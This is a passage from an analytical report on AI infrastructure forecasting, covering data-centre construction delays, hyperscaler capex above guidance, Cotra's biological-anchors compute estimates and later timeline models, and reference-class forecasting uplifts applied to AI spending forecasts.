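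Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, tracks 777 large data centres announced since 2024. It found that about 140 projects, with 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due to open worldwide in 2026. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction in March, and the other 11 had only been announced. Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% of the year's capacity would miss its opening date.

Past results are firmer evidence. Latitude Media reports that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 ran late, mostly those of smaller and newer developers, though Sightline's own announcement gives the 26% as a share of capacity. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that nearly 6 gigawatts still opened that year, a record. If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 slipped, the remaining 8 would still beat that record by a third. Capacity can grow very fast even when many projects are late, because developers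 promise even faster growth.

News reports soon used these counts to claim that half of America's new data centres faced delay or cancellation. The research firm SemiAnalysis strongly disagreed. In the six months to June 2026, its forecasts of North American capacity at the end of the year had changed by only about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they lease. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that the pessimists took press releases at face value. A new developer with no customer, no permits and no equipment on order had no realistic chance of opening a gigawatt campus within a year, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

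They also dispute Sightline's count of 5 gigawatts under construction, estimating that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted 12 gigawatts under construction out of 24 planned for the US in 2026. Jefferies and Sightline also disagree on how much was planned, so the percentages depend heavily on which projects each firm includes.

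SemiAnalysis is probably right that the alarming figures include many projects that experienced buyers would have ignored. But its forecast could be stable without being accurate, and it had already discounted the dates that developers announced. Its argument therefore shows that a well-informed outsider may be able to predict when data centres open, but not that developers meet their announced dates. All three firms also sell their data to investors or energy companies, and surprising conclusions help them sell it.

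### Promised and actual dates

Knuhtsen and colleagues give some of the most detailed comparisons of promised and actual dates. In March 2025 the developer DataOne, which had never built a data centre in the US, promised to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site to the cloud company Nebius within four months. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took far longer than constructing the building. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 megawatts took ten or eleven months, about 2.6 times as long as promised. In mid-December the site had around 25 megawatts running, and its target for the end of the year was 100.

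That case also shows a weakness of judging progress from above. The shell went up very quickly, so an analyst who tracked only the shell would have been too optimistic. SemiAnalysis spotted the delay by counting chillers on the roof.

The table sets some other promises against the latest evidence.

| Site | Promise | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas (Core Scientific) | Part of 250 megawatts due by the end of 2025 | Several buildings without chillers in late October 2025 |
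| Shackelford County, Texas (OpenAI) | First building in the second half of 2026 | SynMax expects December 2026 at the earliest |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (OpenAI) | Operating in late 2026 | Oracle expects the first half of 2027, SemiAnalysis 2029 |
| Saline Township, Michigan (OpenAI) | Complete in late 2027 | On schedule in June 2026, according to Oracle |

Core Scientific blamed permits, weather and a redesign to accommodate new Nvidia hardware. These are ordinary problems, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think an experienced operator would have allowed for them in its timetable and budget, so leaving them out looks like the planning fallacy.

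xAI's Colossus in Memphis is the usual counterexample. xAI had the first phase running in 122 days, roughly a third of the low end of the typical building time. It did so partly by fitting out an existing industrial building, which spared it the work of putting up a new one. Other labs can copy that only where they find a suitable building and enough power.

A data centre can also be built quickly and still finish later than forecast. Ten or eleven months for 50 megawatts is quick by the industry's standards, and Knuhtsen and colleagues praise DataOne for it, but a customer who had planned on four months would still have been short of compute for half a year. Slow construction does a lab no harm if the builder gives an accurate completion date and the lab orders early enough.

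### OpenAI's Stargate sites

Progress has varied widely among the sites of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme with Oracle and other partners. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, is the clearest success. SynMax judged it on track in April, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), and OpenAI has already trained a model there. But the partners decided not to expand the site.

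Two other Texas sites looked much less advanced in the same month. In Shackelford County, where Vantage Data Centers plans ten buildings totalling 1.4 gigawatts, satellite images showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* notes that Vantage had promised the first building for the second half of 2026. Comparable projects suggested it would be ready in late 2027. At the 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, only one building was visibly under construction.

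OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, all denied that anything was late. They know far more about the projects than satellite images show, but they also had investors to reassure. A denial is easier to defend without a full published timetable, and Latitude Media reports that Stargate does not share its timelines.

The New Mexico site shows how the lack of a gas pipeline can delay even a well-funded project. Oracle planned to power the site with two on-site gas plants, each kept just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the limit that triggers stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one of them could emit up to 521 tons. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. New Mexico had already refused in March to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis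 moved its estimate for first power to 2029, more than two years after the original date. Repeating the same data hall design could not have prevented this delay, because the pipeline was bespoke. This fits the earlier argument that a purpose-built power supply makes a modular site riskier.

The Michigan campus is the one that seems to be on schedule, although its quoted price more than doubled. Oracle (2026) reported in June that all of the buildings there were under construction and the first was nearly finished.

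MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its partners have halted the planned sites in the UK and Norway, and that Oracle delayed several of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028. Unless someone revives the halted sites, they will be missing from later studies of overruns, as cancelled projects are from the IT data.

A late site can make a lab's spending forecast too high or too low. A lab that pays rent only after delivery will spend less than it expected on that contract. But if its customers can't wait, it has to rent elsewhere at short notice, as Anthropic did in 2026. Google has a deal worth about $30 billion to rent 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, which SynMax describes as a hedge against delays in Google's own construction. At roughly $920 million a month, Google would pay more than $11 per GPU-hour, several times the usual rent for an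 H100, although the chips are presumably newer and faster.

### Capital spending above guidance

Large technology companies have repeatedly spent more than they told investors to expect. The table compares their capex guidance at the start of a year with what they later reported, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

| Company and year | Guidance | Actual | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
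| Meta, 2024 | $30–37 billion | $39 billion | 1.2 |
| Meta, 2025 | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | 1.2 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | About $75 billion | $91 billion | 1.2 |
| Amazon, 2025 | About $105 billion | About $130 billion | 1.2 |

Amazon's guidance was looser than the others', saying only that the $26.3 billion it spent in the last quarter of 2024 was a reasonable guide to the pace for 2025. For 2024, Alphabet and Amazon said that spending would rise but gave no total. Microsoft's forecast is harder to score because it covered only AI data centres, where the company said it would invest about $80 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025. Its total capex for that year was $88 billion, which includes other spending.

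Analysts' forecasts missed by more than the companies' own. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts' forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that the largest cloud companies would raise capex by about 20%, but the increase was more than 50% in both years. That is an error ratio of at least 1.25. At the start of 2026, Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Their full-year results are due in early 2027.

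Guidance covers a year's spending and isn't tied to a fixed amount of capacity, so these ratios may not be modest cost overruns, even though they all fall on the same side of 1. Alphabet's $91 billion would include a 22% overrun if it bought exactly the data centres it planned, but no overrun if it paid the expected prices and bought 22% more.

The second explanation fits most cases better. Construction costs were rising by 5% or 6% a year, and the companies presumably allowed for some of that in their guidance. Buildings are also the smaller part of the bill. At Saline, chips and networking make up about two-thirds of the total. The price of a given amount of computing has been falling, though a shortage of chips or memory could push it up for a while. Delays would have reduced spending within the year. Higher volume must therefore account for most of the excess spending, and possibly more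 than all of it.

Companies can build more in a year without selling more that year, because they also build for customers who have signed contracts but not yet started paying. Wang (2025) reports in *Funding stalls for Oracle's Michigan datacenter as Blue Owl bows out* that in December 2025 Oracle raised its capex outlook for the fiscal year to $50 billion in the same results that showed its cloud revenue falling short of expectations. Oracle was buying more capacity largely because of OpenAI's promises. If those promises prove too optimistic, Oracle could finish every building on time and on budget and still have spent far too much.

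## Whether the compute that advanced AI requires can be estimated at all

"Advanced AI" has several competing definitions, so people may disagree about when a lab has built it and what it cost. A lab's spending through 2030 will eventually be recorded in its accounts, but the compute it needs to build an AI that can do a scientist's job depends on what counts as doing the job and on which training methods researchers have found by then.

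A forecast can be roughly right about spending but wrong about progress in training methods, or the reverse. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 was about twice the cost of the largest known run. But her model, which included that forecast, put the arrival of transformative AI around 2050, which now looks too late, mostly because training methods improved much faster than she assumed. Superforecasters in 2022 underestimated the cost of the largest run about 11-fold, but Hadshar's comparison shows that they expected faster progress in training methods than Cotra did, which was closer to the truth. Their forecast of that progress covered only image recognition, so its success may be partly luck.

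### Biological anchors

Cotra's report on "biological anchors" is probably the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require. She used that term for a model whose copies, once running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking bioanchors*, she first estimated how many operations it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and then estimated when a lab could afford them.

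Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The answer depends on whether the training began at birth or with the first animals that had neurons. She considered six possibilities and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
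| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
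| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, she thought the direct calculation gave far too low an estimate, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural equivalents. The calculation also implied a good chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft, would already have been transformative.

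The genome and neural network anchors use the brain's speed instead of its total computation:

C = F × H × n

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The number of data points, n, rises with the number of parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra called H the largest source of uncertainty. It ranges over nine orders of magnitude, and C rises in proportion to it.

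The anchors' medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹. That range of 13 orders of magnitude is too wide to estimate cost. It matters less for estimating dates, because available compute grows exponentially. If compute grows tenfold a year, it reaches the highest median 13 years after the lowest.

The second step finds the first year t in which a lab can afford the training run:

C ÷ A(t) ≤ S(t) × P(t)

A is the improvement in algorithms since 2020, S is the most a lab would spend on one training run, and P is the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending would double about every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP, a limit she based on projects like the Manhattan Project.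 The model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Ajeya Cotra did not claim much precision for her estimates, warning in her 2020 announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that they were "very much in flux".

### Why the date was too late

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten). He found that she had been close on spending and the price of compute, but had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. With smaller errors included, effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold she had forecast. On those figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the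 gap on a logarithmic scale.

GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Starting from GPT-3's level, effective compute would reach the anchor by about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or by about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because she thought progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a benchmark that researchers could work on directly. Without her adjustment, efficiency would have risen about 68% a year, still far below 200%. Most of the error therefore came from the evidence she had, which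 was about an easy task. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher quoted by Alexander, pointed out that the model used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. It therefore allowed for an error of many orders of magnitude in the compute required, but very little error in how quickly labs would approach that amount. The model gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as the dates forecasters now consider most likely.

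Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander argues that no such AI had appeared by early 2026, and that correcting two of Cotra's growth rates would have made her forecast look very good. His argument is fair, but wrong inputs are easier to identify in hindsight.

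### Changing the inputs

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date to 2040, partly because she revised her hardware estimates. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used for reference, and large companies paid a third to a half of public rental prices. She also raised her estimate of utilisation from a third to a half, which now looks optimistic beside the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume. Together these changes meant a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had thought.

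Her most important reason was that she had changed the goal. She had pictured a model that could do almost all scientific research, but now thought it would be enough to automate most research on AI itself, because that would soon lead to more capable models. This lowered her estimate of the compute required without any new evidence about brains.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the model another way, by replacing some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' answers. The table compares both sets of values with recent rates, converted from the growth figures above.

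| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 0.55 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 | |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that a lab could afford the training by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moved to about 2090, with a range from 2065 to after 2100. The biggest cause was that they expected spending to grow more slowly. The forecasts are for averages over decades, so a few fast years don't refute them, but progress so far has been faster than either set of inputs predicted on every measure.

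The superforecasters would probably not have accepted even the 2090 date. Their inputs imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They evidently disagreed with Cotra's compute requirement, her method or her definition, as well as her growth rates.

### Later models

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up research on AI. In his version, full automation of the economy arrives around 2040 and requires 10³⁶ effective FLOP. *Takeoff speeds update*, published in February 2025, reduced that requirement by a factor of 5,000, to 2 × 10³². It started from existing models instead of the brain, and assumed that the best AI of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% would take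 a millionfold increase in effective FLOP, so going from 2.5% to 100% would take a roughly 200,000-fold increase.

The lower requirement alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Faster growth in effective compute alone, about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, moved it from 2040 to late 2034. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the average over several scenarios was 2030. But the 2.5% is a judgement that the update calls hard to support with evidence.

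The update also shows that a model of requirements can give a wrong estimate of spending. It forecast that the data centres that train the leading models of 2027 would cost about $10 billion to build. OpenAI's Abilene site alone cost about three times that, and the update's author later agreed that the figure was very likely too low.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group behind AI 2027, bases its estimate on AI coding performance rather than on the brain. It uses "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The group extends the trend in time horizons to the level it thinks an AI would need to replace a lab's whole coding staff, and uses that to set the effective compute required. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and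 investment, and for AI's own contribution to research. With median inputs, the model predicts a superhuman coder in 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the group's previous model. The delay came mostly from modelling AI's contribution differently, and less from new evidence.

One input, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the one before, has an especially large effect on the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that this input could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has 8 inputs instead of 33. Its date of about 2032 doesn't confirm the coding forecast because it is for a different milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

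Benchmarks are a better basis for estimates than the brain, because forecasters can check a benchmark trend every few months. But forecasters still have to guess what score amounts to "advanced AI", and their estimates depend heavily on that guess, much as Cotra's depended on her biological anchors.

### Why AI gets cheaper and more expensive at once

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of a given level of AI performance, measured by scores on five benchmarks, had fallen 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

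The rate at which prices fall varies by capability. Prices fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. If so, some of the early fall was in profit margins rather than costs. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, an earlier study, found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen.

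These prices are for running a finished model. The cost of training one to a fixed standard falls more slowly. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, that cost falls about 4.5-fold a year (3 × 1.49).

Frontier labs keep spending more. Anthropic's compute spending has risen from $433 million in 2023 to close to $40 billion a year now, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Spending can rise while costs fall because labs put the savings into more capable models. Each year, the largest runs use five times as many operations and each operation counts for three times as much, so effective compute grows about 15-fold, which far outweighs the 4.5-fold fall in cost.

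A fixed compute requirement can therefore become affordable even if no lab raises its budget. Suppose a capability would take 5.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train with today's methods, which would cost $1 trillion at the prices in the earlier training-run example. Suppose also that no lab will spend more than $15 billion on one run.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
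| 0 | 5.4 × 10²⁹ | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 trillion |
| 1 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ | $224 billion |
| 2 | 6.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | $50 billion |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | $11 billion |

At the rates in the table, the run becomes affordable within three years. If efficiency doubled and prices halved every two and a half years, roughly as Cotra assumed, reaching that point would take more than seven years. If the table's rates held and the budget also grew 3.5-fold a year, it would take about a year and a half.

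Someone still has to pay for the experiments that produce better algorithms. A lab that waits for the price to fall relies on its rivals to keep spending and will reach the capability after they do.

### Can anyone underestimate a requirement that nobody can specify?

A cost overrun can only be measured against a fixed scope, and "advanced AI" doesn't have one. A critic could therefore say that labs cannot have underestimated what it requires, because there is no true figure to compare with their estimates.

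The evidence on definitions supports the critic. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 when the institute defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound change. They gave 3.75% to transformative AI, defined as growth of more than 15% in world output in one year. The AI Futures Project cites a survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Estimates also depend on assumptions. A reader commenting on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's review, recalled writing a report in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. The reader explained this in the introduction and focused the report on a flowchart of possible paths.

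But the objection does not hold for capabilities named in advance. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded a survey that asked experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as providing phone banking services as well as a human. Even then, the grader found it "hard and subjective" to decide when AI had first reached a milestone. A score on a fixed test is less open to dispute.

An estimate of required compute is harder to score than a predicted date, because scoring it also requires knowing how much compute was used, which labs rarely publish. Even a published figure would only be an upper limit on the requirement, since the first lab to reach a capability may have used much more compute than it needed. That excess can be large if the methods behind GPT-5 really could let a lab match an earlier model with a tenth of the pre-training.

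A very wide estimate can still be useful if its limits are testable. Holden Karnofsky, who summarised Cotra's method in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, argued that the method was meant for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. Sutskever's claim that $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI would have been much more informative with a test and a date.

Cotra's lifetime anchor may already have proved too low. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same run would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020's methods, or 12 times the anchor's median. World output has not grown 15% in a year, so by that definition the anchor was too low, unless the economic effects are delayed. The short-horizon anchor is about 800 times Grok 4's 2020-equivalent compute. Effective compute would reach it around the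 start of 2028 if it kept growing 15-fold a year from Grok 4, though no larger run is publicly known.

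## Whether reference-class forecasting would have done better

Reference-class forecasting adjusts an estimate according to how far earlier estimates for similar projects missed. A forecaster can use it without specifying what advanced AI requires, but has to decide which past projects count as similar. An uplift taken from construction projects would have brought OpenAI's forecasts of its 2026 cash burn closer to the likely outcome, but would have made most of the other AI forecasts tested below less accurate.

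### How the method works

The method grew out of the outside view that Kahneman and Tversky recommended in the 1970s. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

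Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for construction budgets:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest at least 20 to 30.
2. Calculate each project's cost overrun and put the results in order.
3. Decide what chance of going over budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that only that share of the class exceeded, and add it to the new estimate as an uplift.

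If U(p) is the overrun that a share p of the class stayed within, the calculation is:

budget = estimate × (1 + U(p))

In Flyvbjerg's class of 172 roads, 80% had overruns of 32% or less. A planner who accepts a 20% chance of going over budget would therefore raise a £100 million estimate to £132 million. Accepting a 50% chance lowers the budget to £115 million, and accepting a 10% chance raises it to £145 million. A government that funds many roads can accept a 50% chance because savings on some will offset overruns on others, but a company with one huge project can't count on such offsets.

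*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version that moves the planner's own estimate towards the class average. The usual formula is:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. Suppose a planner expects a site to cost $4 billion, similar sites have averaged $7 billion, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is $5.2 billion. If past estimates had no relation to outcomes, r would be zero and the corrected estimate would be the $7 billion average.

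### Britain's uplifts

In 2003 the British Treasury told government departments to correct their estimates for optimism, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport published these uplifts the following year:

| Project type | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrun | Uplift for a 20% chance of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
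| Buildings | 4–51%, no probabilities given | |
| IT | 10–200%, no probabilities given | |

The ranges for buildings and IT came from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's earlier review of 50 public projects. IT is the category closest to developing an AI model, but its range of 10% to 200% is too wide to help a planner much.

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup checked the business case for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism. Arup applied the 57% rail uplift and got £400 million.

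The tram project's own risk analysis put the chance of costs rising more than 15% at one in ten. Flyvbjerg and Budzier, who reviewed the project for a public inquiry, give the eventual overrun as 52% in real terms. That figure covers the whole project, so it doesn't test Arup's figure directly, but it falls between the two rail uplifts. The planners had an outside view but relied on a more detailed inside view.

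### Whether uplifts make budgets more accurate

The best evidence on reference-class forecasting comes from British transport. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 39 large projects that the government approved after 2003. They went over budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% in Mott MacDonald's review, and 62% finished within budget when the government had aimed for 50%. American planners instead simulated each project's risks. They set budgets that should have been enough 70% of the time, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within them.

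The British improvement was probably smaller than it looks. Mott MacDonald reviewed many kinds of public projects, but 35 of Park's 39 were roads. Roads in Flyvbjerg's data had gone only 20.4% over budget without uplifts. Adding the 15% road uplift to those estimates would have reduced the average overrun to about 5% (1.204 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.05), the same as Park's result. So the uplift seems to have reduced the average overrun, as intended, without planners getting any better at estimating.

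Individual projects remained hard to predict. Park's British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Their standard deviation was 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for Flyvbjerg's older roads. Park also left out cancelled projects and compared costs with estimates made after full design, when much of the cost growth has already happened.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. The method improved forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. A study of road projects in Iceland found little reason to adopt it because the existing estimates were good. A study of one very large Danish public project found no improvement. Most of the favourable evidence concerns construction, and one of the reviewed articles found no statistically validated research on the method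 outside engineering.

More accurate cost estimates don't always lead to better decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, in which adding uplifts to the cost estimates would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain. An AI lab that added a large uplift to every proposal could also reject profitable data centres.

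Project sponsors can also game the method by submitting a lower first estimate when they expect an uplift. Flyvbjerg warns that managers tend to spend a reserve because it is there, which would be hard for a lab to avoid, since its researchers can nearly always find a use for spare compute.

### A test on AI forecasts

The calculations in the table are original to this report. They add 62%, the mean overrun that strategy+business quotes for big projects, to each AI forecast whose outcome is known or nearly known. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The 2026 burn is OpenAI's latest forecast. The outcome for Sutskever's estimate is OpenAI's compute spending from 2024 to 2026, including the $50 billion it expected to spend this year.

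| Forecast | Original | With uplift | Outcome | Error ratio before | Error ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever (2017), hardware for AGI | 10 | 16.2 | about 73 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Cotra (2020), costliest run in 2025 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI (early 2025), burn in 2025 | 7 | 11.3 | 8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI (early 2025), burn in 2026 | 8 | 13.0 | 45 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI (September 2025), burn in 2026 | 17 | 27.5 | 45 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
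| OpenAI (February 2026), burn in 2026 | 25 | 40.5 | 45 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Alphabet (2025), capex in 2025 | 75 | 121.5 | 91 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Dean (2025), leading lab's compute spending in 2026 | 40 | 64.8 | 39 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The uplift improves four of the eight forecasts, but three of those four are for the same company in the same year. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying a forecast by 1.62 reduces its error only if the actual figure was more than about 1.27 times the forecast (the square root of 1.62), so the uplift worsens any forecast that was roughly right or too high.

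The $73 billion is a harsh standard for Sutskever's estimate because it includes the cost of serving users. Without that cost, the total is about $46 billion, based on OpenAI's February forecast of its 2026 training costs. Raising his $10 billion by 447% gives about $55 billion, which is close to that total. But 447% is the average overrun of only the worst 18% of IT projects, so a planner would have had to know in advance that the project would be one of them.

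Following the procedure properly gives a much lower figure. Since 82% of IT projects had overruns of no more than 50%, a planner who accepted an 18% chance of going over budget would have budgeted at most $15 billion. Those statistics also came out after 2017, but the British IT range already existed and would have given a budget of $11 billion to $30 billion.

The close match for OpenAI's February forecast is partly luck. A cost overrun should apply to all of OpenAI's payments, not only to the part that revenue doesn't cover. The forecast implied payments of $55 billion. Raising them by 62% gives $89 billion, and subtracting the expected $30 billion of revenue leaves a burn of $59 billion. That is $14 billion above the $45 billion figure, a smaller miss than the original forecast of $25 billion, which was $20 billion too low.

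Trend extrapolation looks much better, but only in hindsight. Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI's compute costs were about $30 million in 2017 and were expected to be $50 billion in 2026. Applying that growth rate, 2.3-fold a year, in 2017 would have predicted the 2026 figure, but nobody could have calculated the rate without that figure.

The growth rate that OpenAI published in 2018 was 11.5-fold a year, for the compute in the largest training runs. To turn it into a spending forecast, a planner would also have needed to guess how fast chips would improve:

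- If a dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing each year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, spending would have grown 7.7-fold a year and reached $105 billion in 2021.
- If it bought ten times as much each year, close to what Sutskever expected for the speed of AI hardware, spending would have grown only 1.15-fold a year and reached $52 million.

OpenAI probably spent roughly $700 million in 2021, assuming steady growth between the known figures for 2017 and 2024. A forecast extrapolated from 2017 could therefore have been too high or too low by a factor of more than ten. Extrapolating from 2024 would have worked much better, because by then OpenAI had seven years of spending to measure.

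### Which projects count as similar

A planned data centre is a building, an IT project, an American project and a debt-financed project. Each class has a different record of overruns, and nothing about the data centre determines which record to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises under every major interpretation of probability, so a forecaster can't avoid it by stating a degree of belief instead of counting past cases.

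For an AI lab, the choice of class changes the answer about fivefold. The table applies the corrections from several classes to the same $10 billion estimate:

| Class | Correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IT projects, median | None | $10 billion |
| Solar, wind, transmission and pipelines, mean | +12% | $11 billion |
| IT projects, mean | +73% | $17 billion |
| Pioneer chemical plants, estimated during research | × 2.0 | $20 billion |
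| Weapons that needed large technical advances, mean | × 3.4 to 5.0 | $34–50 billion |

A forecaster who wants a particular answer can probably find a respectable reference class that gives it. The choice of statistic also matters, because the fat tail that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in IT costs makes the mean unstable. That is a good reason to base uplifts on percentiles.

Defining the class more narrowly helps only up to a point. In a study of 52 projects that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more properties, but each added property left fewer projects and made the results less reliable. Frontier training runs with both a budget and a cost published would make a tiny class, if there are any. Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants face the same difficulty, because nobody has built one. One group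 recommends comparing fusion plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

A lab could avoid part of the problem of choosing a reference class by splitting its budget. Suppose it plans to spend $7 billion on data centres of a familiar design and $3 billion on developing a new kind of model. Adding the 12% correction to the first part and doubling the second gives a total of $13.8 billion. This is more defensible than putting the whole budget in one class, though the lab still has to assume that AI research resembles a pioneer chemical plant.

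### Railways, telecoms and mistaken demand

Unlike those classes, earlier investment booms capture mistakes about demand, and they suggest cutting a lab's forecasts instead of raising them. In the 1840s British investors lost heavily on railways that carried less traffic than promoters had promised.

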